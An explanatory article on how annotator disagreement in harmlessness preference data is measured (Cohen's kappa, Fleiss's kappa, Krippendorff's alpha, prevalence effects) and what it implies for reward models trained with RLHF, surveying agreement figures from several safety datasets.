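# What low annotator agreement implies for the ceiling of harmlessness training data

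## What is harmlessness data, and how is agreement on it measured?

Harmlessness data is a collection of judgements about how harmful an AI model's responses are. Companies that build chat assistants use it to train the assistants to avoid harmful answers and to test whether the training worked. The judgements come from annotators, people paid to read and label responses, or from other AI models that do the same job. Annotators often disagree about the same response. What a model can learn from their labels depends on how much they disagree and whether the disagreement has a pattern.

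### How preference pairs train an assistant

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

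Harmlessness data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is better. An early and widely used set came from the AI company Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to language models and tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies, picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from there. This produced about 44,000 comparisons.

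Several decisions in that project are relevant to agreement. Bai and colleagues did not define "harmful" and let the workers follow their own intuitions. They selected workers for the sophistication of their dialogues, without checking whether the workers' choices matched anyone else's. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences, including ties, and weighted the rest equally. A pair where one reply is slightly ruder than the other therefore counts as much as a pair where one reply contains a working recipe for poison.

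This reduction is common. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie option in the middle and eight-point scales without one, both of which developers usually collapse to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference in training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

A reward model is a language model with its last stage altered, so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and response instead of more text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, gives that number its meaning. It assigns each response a hidden strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) turns this into

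P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward model fitted only to pairs therefore has no fixed score that separates "safe" from "unsafe".

To fit the model, the developer minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's probabilities clash with the labels. For one pair the loss is

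loss = -log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected))).

In harmlessness data, "chosen" means the less harmful response, so developers reverse the labels of workers who picked the more harmful one. A score gap of 2 in the direction of the label gives a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the opposite direction gives a loss of 2.13.

Suppose 70% of annotators would call response A less harmful and 30% would choose B. Let d be the reward gap, r_A - r_B. The average loss on the pair is then 0.7 log(1 + exp(-d)) + 0.3 log(1 + exp(d)), which is lowest when the model's predicted probability for A is 0.7. This corresponds to a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore assigns a small gap when annotators are split and a large one when they nearly all agree. In the Anthropic interface, however, only the worker holding the conversation labelled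 each pair, so a model can recover the 70% only by pooling many similar pairs.

Bai and colleagues checked how well this works by comparing predicted probabilities with the workers' choices. The predictions of reward models trained only on helpfulness pairs closely matched those choices, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were slightly under-confident.

In the last step, the assistant generates responses to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Annotators don't read most of these responses, so any mistake the reward model learned from its labels also affects how it scores text that nobody has labelled. Bai and colleagues found significant failures once training pushed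 towards scores much higher than usual.

### Pairs, safety labels and severity ratings

Annotators also judge prompts or responses one at a time. They may give a *safe/unsafe label* or a *severity rating*, for example from 1 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, such as Llama Guard, are usually trained on safe/unsafe labels.

The same two people can agree in one format and disagree in another. For example, two annotators might rate responses for harm on a four-point scale, where 3 and 4 count as unsafe. Annotator 1 rates response A as 3 and response B as 2. Annotator 2 is more lenient and rates them 2 and 1. If the developer asks only which response is more harmful, both pick A. If the developer asks for safe/unsafe labels, they agree on B and disagree on A. Their numerical ratings match on neither response, although they differ by only one point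 each time. Pairwise comparisons increase agreement by hiding differences in strictness, but they don't show whether either response was acceptable.

Readers therefore need to consider the label format when interpreting published figures. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports the share of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, to which two language-model annotators gave conflicting safe/unsafe labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point harm scale, and the researchers merged the four points into two classes before computing agreement. Merging hides any disagreement within a class and treats all disagreements between classes as equal, even if the original ratings were only one point apart.

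When a cutoff is used to turn graded harm ratings into verdicts, verdicts near the cutoff are easily reversed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which analyses graded harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is *observed agreement*, p_o, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 responses, with these results:

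| | Annotator 2: unsafe | Annotator 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Annotator 1: safe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 40 responses, so p_o = 0.80. *Chance agreement*, p_e, is the proportion of responses they would still agree on if they labelled independently but each kept their usual rates of "safe" and "unsafe". Both would say "unsafe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the responses and "safe" on another 0.25, so p_e = 0.50.

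Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e) = (0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The term "chance" is slightly misleading, because p_e is a baseline calculated from the overall rates at which annotators use each label, not a measure of how often they guessed.

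That baseline, p_e, depends on the labeling format. If an interface shuffles the order of the two responses, each annotator should pick the first one about half the time. Then p_e is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly 2p_o - 1, so 70% agreement on pairs corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. With safe/unsafe labels, p_e depends on how common unsafe responses are, and the same p_o of 0.80 yields a lower kappa when they are rare. Kappas for pairs and for safety labels are therefore not directly comparable, even when the same annotators provided both.

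*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts several measures related to kappa by the type of data they suit. Scott's pi differs from kappa only in p_e, which it calculates from the pooled label rates of both annotators instead of each annotator's own rates. Fleiss's kappa covers more than two annotators and, despite its name, extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which lets it handle missing labels, any number of annotators, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. The intraclass correlation applies to numerical ratings and gives the share of their variance that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between annotators and random error.

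These choices hardly matter for the table above, where pi is also 0.60 and alpha is 0.602. They matter more for severity ratings. Plain kappa treats a 1 against a 4 as no worse than a 1 against a 2, while weighted kappa and alpha can count smaller differences as partial agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients of the alpha type may suit many annotation tasks better, though their values are even harder to interpret.

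Some variants of the intraclass correlation ignore a constant offset between annotators, such as the lenient Annotator 2's in the earlier example, while others count it as disagreement. Variants also differ in whether they measure the reliability of a single annotator's rating or of the average of several, which is usually more reliable. In any variant, a value near zero is a bad sign for training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) applies the measure to experts' safety ratings and concludes that, at very low values, a label reflects the rater's own framework more than the quality of the response.

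Many fields consider data good if its agreement coefficient is at least 0.8, and treat 0.67 as the minimum acceptable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 rule to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by trained readers. Content analysts at the time wanted to correlate coded variables, and Krippendorff had noticed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when agreement was below 0.8. Training a model on labels is a different use, so this reasoning does not justify applying the rule there.

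### Reliability, validity and accuracy

All these coefficients measure *reliability*, the extent to which labels stay the same when different people assign them or when the same person assigns them again later. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, note that research on language processing very rarely reports how well annotators agree with their own earlier labels, although medical research often does. Measuring both kinds of agreement helps to show whether annotators disagree because they label inconsistently or because each consistently applies a different standard.

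*Validity*, which is separate from reliability, is whether the labels capture what they are meant to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of measuring height with bathroom scales. Repeated weighings make the measurement more reliable, but it still measures weight. Harm labels can also be reliable without being valid. If annotators had to mark every response that mentions a weapon as harmful, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would mislabel a polite refusal to explain bomb-making as harmful and a well-written scam email as harmless.

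Artstein (2012) calls reliability a minimum requirement for an annotation process, and the guideline about weapons shows why reliability alone is not enough. This also matters when choosing between human and AI annotators. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. If that is right, replacing people with a model may raise agreement without bringing the labels closer to the intended judgement.

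*Accuracy* is the share of labels or predictions that match a reference, so it can only be interpreted once the reference is specified. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes accuracy against human labels from accuracy against "oracle" labels, which are the unobserved true labels, and warns that combining labels from several annotators does not produce oracle labels. It is not obvious what would determine the oracle label for harm. It could be the correct reading of a company's written policy, the considered view of most users, or the verdict of specialists. Since Bai and colleagues left "harmful" undefined, the most natural reference for their data is the choice a typical worker of theirs would make.

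### Two meanings of "ceiling"

People who say that disagreement puts a ceiling on a model may mean either of two limits. The *accuracy ceiling* is the highest score any model can reach when marked against a given set of labels. The *learning limit* is how close a model trained on a set of labels can come to the judgement those labels are meant to express.

The accuracy ceiling can be well below the learning limit. Suppose half of a set of responses are harmful, and two annotators each label 80% of the set correctly, with random and independent errors. The annotators agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree on 68% of responses. The accuracy ceiling is 80%, because a flawless model would disagree with the fifth of each annotator's labels that are wrong. The learning limit is close to 100%, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones four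 to one for every kind of response, and a suitable model with enough examples can learn the majority pattern.

If both annotators mark harmless jokes about death as harmful but make no other mistakes, they agree every time. If such jokes make up a tenth of the responses, a model that copies the annotators' mistake scores 100% against their labels but is right on only 90% of the responses. The shared mistake therefore lowers the learning limit while leaving the accuracy ceiling at 100%.

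Reidsma and Carletta produced both patterns in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels in five categories, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its score against the corrupted labels was spuriously high. The size of these effects is specific to the simulation, but their direction follows from the same logic as the two examples above.

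The most common mistake is to treat the accuracy ceiling as a limit on learning. People who make it usually also mistake the agreement figure for the accuracy ceiling (68% in place of 80% in the first example). In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) collected statements from six papers that agreement sets an upper limit, and the meaning varies between them. One paper calls agreement the upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about scoring. Another describes agreement figures as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier", which is easily read as a claim about what a model can know. None of the six cited any evidence, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find a source that established the claim. They did find 20 systems that had scored above the agreement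 between their annotators.

The belief has persisted anyway. It is the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, and *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists more than a dozen later papers and some university lectures that repeat it.

Richie and colleagues tested whether annotator agreement sets a ceiling on model performance, using two simulated annotators who applied the same rule with a large element of chance. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with them, because it always gave the likelier label while each annotator often gave the other one. Agreement and model performance still had a correlation of 0.48 across the simulations, so low agreement suggests that scores will be low. Richie and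 colleagues suspect that this correlation makes it easy to believe that agreement is a strict ceiling.

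## How often do annotators agree about harm?

When two annotators pick the less harmful of two responses, they agree on roughly 60 to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they label single responses as safe or unsafe, they agree on 80% or more. Only a handful of studies support these ranges, and the studies differ in who judged, what they judged and how the researchers measured agreement.

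### Researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues measured agreement only in retrospect. Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the test set and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects.

The figure covers both helpfulness and harm, because the test set came from a pool of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the 320 examples had the same mix, about 100 of them concerned harm. Some of the disagreement may also come from annotators interpreting the undefined word "harmful" differently, rather than from carelessness.

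The sample is also small, at 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58 to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The reward model's choices matched the workers' best, as expected, since it was trained on their labels. But the largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. On a separate set of comparisons Anthropic had built to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while people in another laboratory's test averaged 75%.

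### Ratings of whole conversations

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, collected a different kind of judgement in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Their 324 crowdworkers tried to make AI assistants misbehave, a practice known as red teaming, and scored their own success from 0 to 4. To check these scores, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same five-point scale. Half the transcripts came from a model whose only safety measure was a set of example dialogues in its prompt, and half from a model trained with RLHF.

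Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 when the researchers included the attacker's score as a fourth rating. It rose to 0.49 when they merged scores of 3 and 4 into "successful" and the rest into "unsuccessful", and to 0.55, the highest value they found, when they also left out the attacker's score. Attackers know what they wanted from the model, while reviewers have to infer it from the transcript, which may explain part of the last rise.

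The reviewers judged whether the attacker had got the assistant to "say something bad" at any point in a conversation. This differs considerably from choosing the more harmful of two replies, so the 0.32 does not carry over directly to preference pairs. Ganguli and colleagues also asked the attackers how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but they saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them. They doubted that the workers could judge some attacks at all, since someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can't easily tell whether a recipe for methamphetamine would work.

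### Preferences and safety labels in other projects

Agreement was higher for InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI trained with RLHF. Contractors ranked several responses to each prompt. Those who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI screened only the first group, partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs, so screening does not explain the high agreement.

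The task may explain more of it. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, even when the user asked for something harmful. It had earlier asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The InstructGPT figures therefore mainly measure agreement about which response is better, and harm is only a minor part of that judgment.

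*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, reports agreement on harm separately from agreement on helpfulness. About 70 crowdworkers first checked each response, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. They agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, 60.91% of harmlessness preferences and 62.39% of helpfulness preferences.

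The harmlessness figure overstates how often workers agreed in their own judgments, because a rule settled part of the ranking. Workers could see the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. If a fifth of the pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response, and everyone followed the rule, then agreement on the remaining pairs would be about 51%, barely better than chance. This assumes that the published rate counts pairs. If it counts whole rankings of three or more responses, agreement on each pair was higher.

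A sibling project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), reported somewhat higher agreement, at 66.53% for safety preferences and 69.00% for helpfulness. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%. One plausible reason is that each worker then has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different workers weigh them differently. Bai and colleagues' sample also covered both qualities, but workers judged only one in each comparison.

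Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, report much higher rates for a later dataset. Crowdworkers agreed with the project's researchers 83.8% of the time, with its quality control team 85.1%, and with OpenAI's GPT-4 82.3%. These rates do not separate safety labels from preferences. The judgements were also not independent, because annotators saw GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning before they decided. Two people who see the same suggestion tend to agree, even if neither would have reached that answer alone.

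### The same examples judged singly and in pairs

In theory, annotators should agree more easily when comparing two responses than when rating each one. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this on 720 examples from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two of 33 graduate students judged each example in both formats at different times. For ratings, they scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparisons, they chose A, B or no preference, and said whether the difference was small or large. The instructions asked about "quality", which was deliberately left undefined, so the agreement figure also mixes harm with other aspects of quality.

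Comparing pairs of responses brought no clear gain in agreement over rating responses singly. In the pair format, two students gave the same answer on 59% of examples. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived preferences from the single ratings, with the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as no preference, and agreement was 54%. When they counted "no preference" as compatible with any answer, agreement rose to 81% for pairs and 86% for single ratings. Weighted kappa was almost the same in both formats, at 0.40 and 0.38.

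The students were also inconsistent with themselves. Their choices in the pair format matched the preferences implied by their own ratings on only 60% of examples, about as often as they matched another student's choices. Only about a quarter of the examples with large disagreements in one format had them in the other. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on how the researchers asked the question, and some of it probably came from individual students' inconsistency rather than from differences between students.

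When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed examples with large disagreements, the weighted kappas for preferences rose above 0.60. Removing disagreements raises agreement by construction, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Harm datasets from 2025 and 2026

Recent datasets mostly use safe/unsafe labels or severity ratings. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether 1,050 responses from seven open-weight models complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.57% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.664.

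*Paved with True Intents* deliberately selected hard cases, keeping only prompts to which a group of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students labelled the prompts, and 225 of the prompts received labels from more than one student. Kappa among the students was 0.55 on the merged two-class labels. The students' labels matched the dataset's original labels on 72.5% of prompts.

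In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rated the harmfulness of model responses to prompts with and without images. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.799 overall, but 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Agreement on harm can therefore vary a great deal within one study, depending on which model wrote the response. Agreement was far lower in *MetaHarm* (2025), where crowdworkers judging YouTube videos reached an alpha of 0.21.

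Many recent papers report how well an AI judge agrees with people but not how well people agree with each other. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o matched the majority vote of human annotators on 93.89% of harm severity levels, with a kappa of 0.901. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so a model can match it more closely than it matches any one annotator. Automated judges can also disagree with each other. The three safety classifiers compared in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66.

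The table lists the main measurements between people. A dash means that there is no item count for the agreement figure itself.

| Study | Task | Annotators | Items | Scale | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Choose the more helpful or more harmful response | Researchers against crowdworkers | About 320 pairs | Two-way choice | Observed agreement | About 63% |
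| Ganguli and colleagues | Rate the success of an attack | Three reviewers and the attacker | 1,000 transcripts | Five points | Fleiss's kappa | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Merged to two | Fleiss's kappa | 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Same | Three reviewers only | Same | Merged to two | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
| InstructGPT | Rank responses by overall preference | Training contractors; separate contractors | – | Ranking | Observed agreement | 72.6%; 77.3% |
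| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Label a response as safe or unsafe | Crowdworkers | 333,963 labels in the dataset | Two classes | Observed agreement | 81.68% |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Rank responses by harmlessness | Crowdworkers | 361,903 pairs in the dataset | Ranking | Observed agreement | 60.91% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Choose the safer response | Crowdworkers | – | Preference | Observed agreement | 66.53% |
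| Ji and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety labels and preferences together | Crowdworkers against researchers | – | Mixed | Observed agreement | 83.8% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Choose the better response | Two students per example | 720 pairs | A, B or no preference | Observed agreement; weighted kappa | 59%; 0.40 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Rate the quality of a response | Two students per example | 1,440 responses | Five points | Weighted kappa | 0.48 |
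| Mishra and colleagues | Label a response as harmful or not | Two people | 1,050 responses | Two classes | Observed agreement; kappa | 92.57%; 0.664 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Rate the harm of a borderline prompt | Six students | 225 prompts | Four points, merged to two | Kappa | 0.55 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Rate the harm of a response | One group of annotators | – | Severity rating | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.799 |

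### Why the figures are not directly comparable

A reader who sees 63% in one row and 0.32 in another might conclude that agreement was twice as high in the first study. The two numbers are on different scales. With chance agreement at 0.50, as on a balanced two-way choice, an observed agreement of 63% becomes

kappa = (0.63 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.26.

On this scale, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed slightly less than Ganguli and colleagues' raters, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to mean much. After the same conversion, the BeaverTails figure for harmlessness preferences is 0.22 and the *Safe RLHF* figure is 0.33.

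Agreement also depends on how many answers annotators can choose from. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%, so they would have agreed by chance on 36% of examples. Their observed agreement of 59% therefore gives an unweighted kappa of about 0.36. That is higher than the 0.26 from Anthropic, even though the raw agreement is lower (59% versus 63%).

Crowdworkers marked about 55% of BeaverTails responses as unsafe, so chance agreement is near 51%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is near 0.63. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the two annotators marked only 15% and 10% of responses as harmful, so they would have agreed on 78% by chance. Their observed agreement was eleven percentage points higher than in BeaverTails, but their kappa was only about 0.03 higher because chance agreement was also higher.

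One pair of judges can have higher observed agreement than another but a lower kappa. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful with those of two experts. The model agreed with one expert on 86.8% of replies (kappa 0.327) and with the other on 80.0% (kappa 0.387).

Merging scale points changes kappa without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose two annotators rate 100 responses from 1 to 4, and each uses every point 25 times. They agree on all the 1s and all the 4s, but they give the same rating to only ten of the responses in between. On the other 40, one annotator says 2 and the other says 3. The same ratings then produce three different kappas:

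| How the researcher treats the scale | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four points | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Merges 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Keeps 1 separate and merges 2, 3 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 1.00 |

In Ganguli and colleagues' data, merging the ratings into two categories raised kappa from 0.32 to 0.49, so many of the disagreements must have been between ratings on the same side of the cutoff. In *Paved with True Intents*, too, most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. But merging doesn't remove disagreements between that scale's two middle points, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", because they are on opposite sides of the cutoff.

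The choice of statistic can matter as much as the cutoff. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o's safety judgements with those of human annotators. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the average kappa from 0.64 to 0.67. The choice made a larger difference in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where one set of harm ratings had a low alpha but a high Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed for skewed data. Most of the disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful".

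### Agreement within one group and between two

Most of the figures in the table measure agreement within a single group: those for InstructGPT, BeaverTails, *Safe RLHF*, Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, and the recent datasets, as well as the 0.55 among Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers. Bai and colleagues' 63% measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and the PKU-SafeRLHF rates measure agreement between people with different roles in the project. Ganguli and colleagues' 0.32 and 0.49 measure agreement across a mix of reviewers and attackers.

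High agreement between researchers and workers can be misleading. The BeaverTails researchers inspected a sample of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Two workers who each match the researchers on 90% of pairs should agree with each other on at least 80%, yet the workers agreed on only 61% of harmlessness preferences. The researchers were probably approving labels they could already see. *Safe RLHF* calls its version of this check an "approval rate". An inspector who finds either order of two responses acceptable will approve whichever one the worker chose, so approval can be common even where blind choices often differ.

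Two very different situations could produce the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported between researchers and workers. Both groups might share one standard, from which each person departs at random on a quarter of pairs. Any two people would then agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, whichever group they came from. Alternatively, each group might follow its own standard with perfect consistency, and the two standards might conflict on 37% of pairs.

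A reward model that had learned the workers' standard perfectly would match the researchers on 75% of pairs in the first situation and 63% in the second. The largest reward model scored slightly above the workers' 63%, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement was random. But with only 320 comparisons, a gap of a point or two could easily be chance.

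## Why does kappa fall when one category is rare?

Two annotators who agree on 90 of 100 responses can have a kappa of 0.80, 0.44 or slightly below zero, depending on how those 90 agreements divide between "safe" and "unsafe". In each row of the table below, the annotators disagree on ten responses, and each annotator labels five of those ten "unsafe".

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Each annotator's rate of "unsafe" | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
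|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.905 | -0.05 |

All of the change in kappa comes from chance agreement, p_e. When each annotator says "safe" half the time, p_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. At 90%, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. At 95%, it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than the annotators' actual agreement, so kappa is negative.

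Kappa also equals 1 - (1 - p_o)/(1 - p_e), or 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement. Annotators who labelled independently at the rates in the table would disagree on 50 responses in the top row, 18 in the middle row and 9.5 in the bottom row. Ten actual disagreements are a fifth of the number expected in the top row but more than half of the number expected in the middle row, so kappa is lower in the middle row.

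Kappa falls slowly at first as agreements shift from one label to the other. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a web page from the University at Buffalo, plots this change. The top row starts with 45 agreements on each label. When the split becomes 55 and 35, kappa falls only to 0.79. At 75 and 15 it is 0.69, and most of the fall comes after that.

Agreement needs this correction because two annotators can agree often even when one gives every item the same answer. In Bland's example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, one observer answers "no" to all 100 items and agrees with a colleague on 80 of them because the colleague says "no" 80 times. When harm is rare, an annotator who marks everything "safe" without reading it will agree with a careful colleague almost every time. In both cases p_o equals p_e, so kappa is zero.

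Kappa is also zero if the annotator did read everything and found nothing to flag. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for samples in which one annotator used only the dominant label, despite high agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that some other coefficients use a different baseline and often stay higher in such cases, though statisticians dispute whether they are better.

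### The same annotators with a rarer harm

In the table above, both the rate of harm and the annotators' agreement on it change from row to row. When one annotator says "unsafe", the other agrees 90% of the time in the top row, half the time in the middle row and never in the bottom row. Kappa might therefore be falling because the annotators are worse at recognising unsafe responses in the lower rows. Holding their skill fixed removes that explanation.

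Suppose two annotators each label 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe responses correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of responses, whatever the prevalence of harm. But the rate at which each says "unsafe" does depend on prevalence. If a share π of the responses is unsafe, that rate is

r = 0.95π + 0.05(1 - π),

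and chance agreement is r² + (1 - r)². The last column of the table shows how often the second annotator confirms an "unsafe" label from the first.

| Prevalence of unsafe responses | Each annotator's rate of "unsafe" | p_o | p_e | Kappa | "Unsafe" labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.905 | 0.500 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 20% | 23% | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.905 | 0.759 | 0.61 | 66% |
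| 5% | 9.5% | 0.905 | 0.828 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.905 | 0.889 | 0.14 | 19% |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, yet kappa drops from 0.81 to 0.14. Bland gives a formula for this case, in which q is the probability that an annotator labels a response correctly:

kappa = π(1 - π) / [π(1 - π) + q(1 - q)/(2q - 1)²].

The term π(1 - π) is the variance of the true labels. It is 0.25 when half the responses are unsafe and about 0.01 when 1% are. The other term in the denominator comes from the annotators' errors and stays at 0.059. Kappa is therefore the share of the denominator that comes from real differences between responses, much like the intraclass correlation. When nearly all responses are safe, there are few real differences, so errors at the same rate account for most of the variation in the labels.

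At a prevalence of 1%, 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe. Each annotator correctly flags 95 of them but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Independent errors seldom fall on the same response, so the second annotator flags only 115 of the 590 responses that the first one flags. Most of each annotator's "unsafe" labels are wrong, even though each annotator labels 95% of all responses correctly.

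Real annotators may judge one kind of response more accurately than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, also consider observers who recognise 70% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones. If annotators recognised unsafe and safe responses at those rates, they would agree on 74% of a set that was half unsafe, with a kappa of 0.45. On a set with 1% unsafe responses, they would agree on 90%, with a kappa of 0.08. Agreement rises because more of the set consists of safe responses, which these annotators judge more accurately. Kappa falls for the reason given above.

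These calculations assume independent errors, but Thompson and Walter (1988) caution in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* that errors in paired measurements may not be. If certain harmless responses look dangerous to everyone, annotators will wrongly flag the same ones, and kappa will be higher than in the table even though the labels are no more accurate.

### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

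Annotators can agree on most items and still have a low kappa if both use one label much more than the other. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with two tables of 100 items, each with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when the annotators agree on 40 items in one category and 45 in the other, but 0.32 when they agree on 80 and 5.

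*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports an example of this paradox, in which three raters assessed 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities, and nearly all had assigned them to individuals. Reported agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. The raters also judged whether each trial was of good or poor quality. Those labels were more evenly split, and agreement was 87% with a kappa of 0.74.

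Zec and colleagues warn that the paradox becomes evident once one category exceeds 60% of items. That threshold seems too low for accurate annotators. With the 95% accuracy assumed above, kappa is still 0.80 when one category makes up 60% of items.

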